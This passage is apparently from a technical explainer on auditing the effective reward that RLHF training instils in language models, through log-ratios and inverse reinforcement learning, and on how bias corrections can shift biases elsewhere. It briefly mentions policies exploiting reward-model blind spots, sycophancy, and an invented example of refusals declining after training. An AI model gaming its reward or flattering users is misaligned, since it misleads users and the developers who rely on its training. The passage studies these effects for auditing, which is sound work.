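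Razin and colleagues also trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its log-ratios identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. A response can have a high effective reward and still be so unlikely that it never appears, so the size of a gap matters only for responses the policy produces.

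### Inferring a reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a trained model's outputs as the choices of an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain them. It doesn't need $\beta$ or the trained model's probabilities, so an outside auditor could use it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover the effective reward in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used PPO and a toxicity classifier to make two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the originals, and fitted a linear reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. On held-out sentences, half of them toxic, this reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

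They also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger one, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. The second match means little, because even the true reward had hardly any effect.

The method can recover a known objective, but this design couldn't have uncovered an unknown one, because the researchers compared outputs they had already selected as non-toxic or toxic.

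*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) estimates a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. For each prompt, it compares one output from the trained model with one from the original. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features and that the trained model's output beats the original's with probability $\sigma(\alpha(r_1 - r_2))$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their respective rewards and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bayesian inference then gives a range for each weight. The data are split into five rounds, and inference in each round starts from the previous round's result.

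On models trained to be less toxic, the average recovered reward identified the trained model's output in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords, high uncertainty about the reward distinguished the marked outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own score achieved an AUC of at most 0.58.

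This approach is closer to the log-ratio than it looks. Suppose an auditor sees outputs $a$ and $b$ and knows that one comes from each model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ comes from the trained model is

$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\Big),$$

if the original model is also the reference. With enough data and flexible enough features, the recovered reward would therefore be the log-ratio, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. Unfinished training and shifts learned on other prompts would distort it in the same way.

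### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect data leave the reward partly undetermined. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change behaviour, and behaviour alone can't separate the reward's scale from $\beta$. The problem is more serious when features occur together. If every long response in the data is confident and every short one hesitant, a bonus of 0.3 for length fits exactly as well as a bonus of 0.3 for confidence. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two, but short confident responses and long hesitant ones will.

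Joselowitz and colleagues' procedure produced a slightly different reward function at each of 60 stages. Eight of these functions had similarly high accuracy, but some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a weakness in an audit, where the choice would reflect the auditor's preference rather than the evidence.

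Bou and colleagues try to narrow the range of possible rewards. On Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds reduced the log-determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, from −196 to −897, while accuracy hardly changed (76.0% to 75.2%). Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra certainty came from the approximation. If the five rounds used more pairs, some narrowing is expected. In either case, the range covers only weighted sums of the chosen features, and a narrow range can still exclude the true reward.

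Retraining with the recovered reward is a tougher test. A model trained with PPO on the reward recovered after one round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

### Separating the optimiser from the reward

If an audit finds an effective bonus for length, inverse reinforcement learning can't show whether it came from the reward model or the optimiser, because a bias towards length in either would produce the same outputs. The log-ratio method subtracts the stated reward, which removes some reward errors but not all. For example, a reward model might favour length only on essays, but the fine-tuned model might then give longer answers to arithmetic questions too. The stated reward ignores length on arithmetic, so subtracting it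 would not remove the bonus there.

Only a comparison across optimiser settings can separate these causes. The developer estimates the effective reward in each run of the step-size and optimiser tests from the previous section, keeping the reference model and $\beta$ the same. If halving the step size cuts a length bonus from 0.034 to 0.017, for example, finite steps or sampling noise probably caused the bonus. Comparing runs at equal reward matters here too, because a policy that has trained for longer usually has larger log-ratios.

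### Comparing the result with what the developer wanted

An effective reward describes only what training favoured. To judge it, the developer needs a list, written before training, of which behaviours should stay fixed and how much change is acceptable. The numbers below are invented and describe a model trained to solve mathematics problems.

| Behaviour | Before | After | After, with half-size steps | Judgement | Response |
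|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in answers to simple questions | 40 | 70 | 55 | Harmful | Change the optimiser |
| Refuses dangerous requests | 96% | 88% | 88% | Harmful | Change the reward |
| Uses headings | 10% | 35% | 34% | Harmless | Leave it |
| Admits uncertainty when wrong | 20% | 32% | 26% | Helpful | Make it explicit |

About half of the helpful change disappeared with smaller steps, so switching optimisers later could remove it without anyone noticing. If the developer wants the model to admit uncertainty, the stated objective should reward that.

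Changing the optimiser is appropriate for effects that depend on its settings, but it can also affect everything else the model learns. If the current settings are too useful to give up, the developer can add an explicit counter-term to the reward. In the example with responses A and B, the counter-term would subtract 0.139 from A's reward. A fixed counter-term cancels a constant bonus, but a finite-step push varies during training, so the correction may be too large at one stage and too small at another.

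If the effect persists across optimisers, the developer should change the reward or the coded loss. Developers commonly do this by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. However, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, because a policy that exploits the model's blind spots also produces the data for the next reward model. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

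### How one correction can strengthen another bias

Counter-terms and changes to the reward usually target one feature, and other features may move with it. Suppose that length and confidence follow a normal distribution across the reference model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. If the reward adds $w_1$ per unit of length and $w_2$ per unit of confidence, the optimum shifts their averages by

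$$\frac{w_1 - 0.5\,w_2}{\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w_2 - 0.5\,w_1}{\beta}.$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = \beta = 0.1$, average length and average confidence both rise by 0.5. If $w_1$ is set to zero, which removes the length bonus, average length falls to 0.5 below its original value. The reward for confidence is unchanged, but the rise in confidence doubles to 1 because the length bonus no longer limits it.

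Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their length-penalty runs, with four seeds for each of three strengths, show what it can look like in a language model:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
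| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the correction successful. Such a strong penalty may also have hurt factual answers directly, by cutting words the model needed. The drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than the rise in confidence, though the drop is harmful whatever its cause.

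Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always separate a clean correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. They construct four reference models for which all such scores are identical, but the same correction leads to a different outcome with each. The evaluator has to measure both the true reward and the features that the correction did not target, using responses from policies optimised on the original and corrected rewards.

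A review of 30 published bias corrections found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. The review recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and testing with two or more reference models. A developer would therefore need to retest the whole list of fixed behaviours after every correction, using responses from the newly trained model. These tests would still miss a bias that had moved to a feature not on the list.
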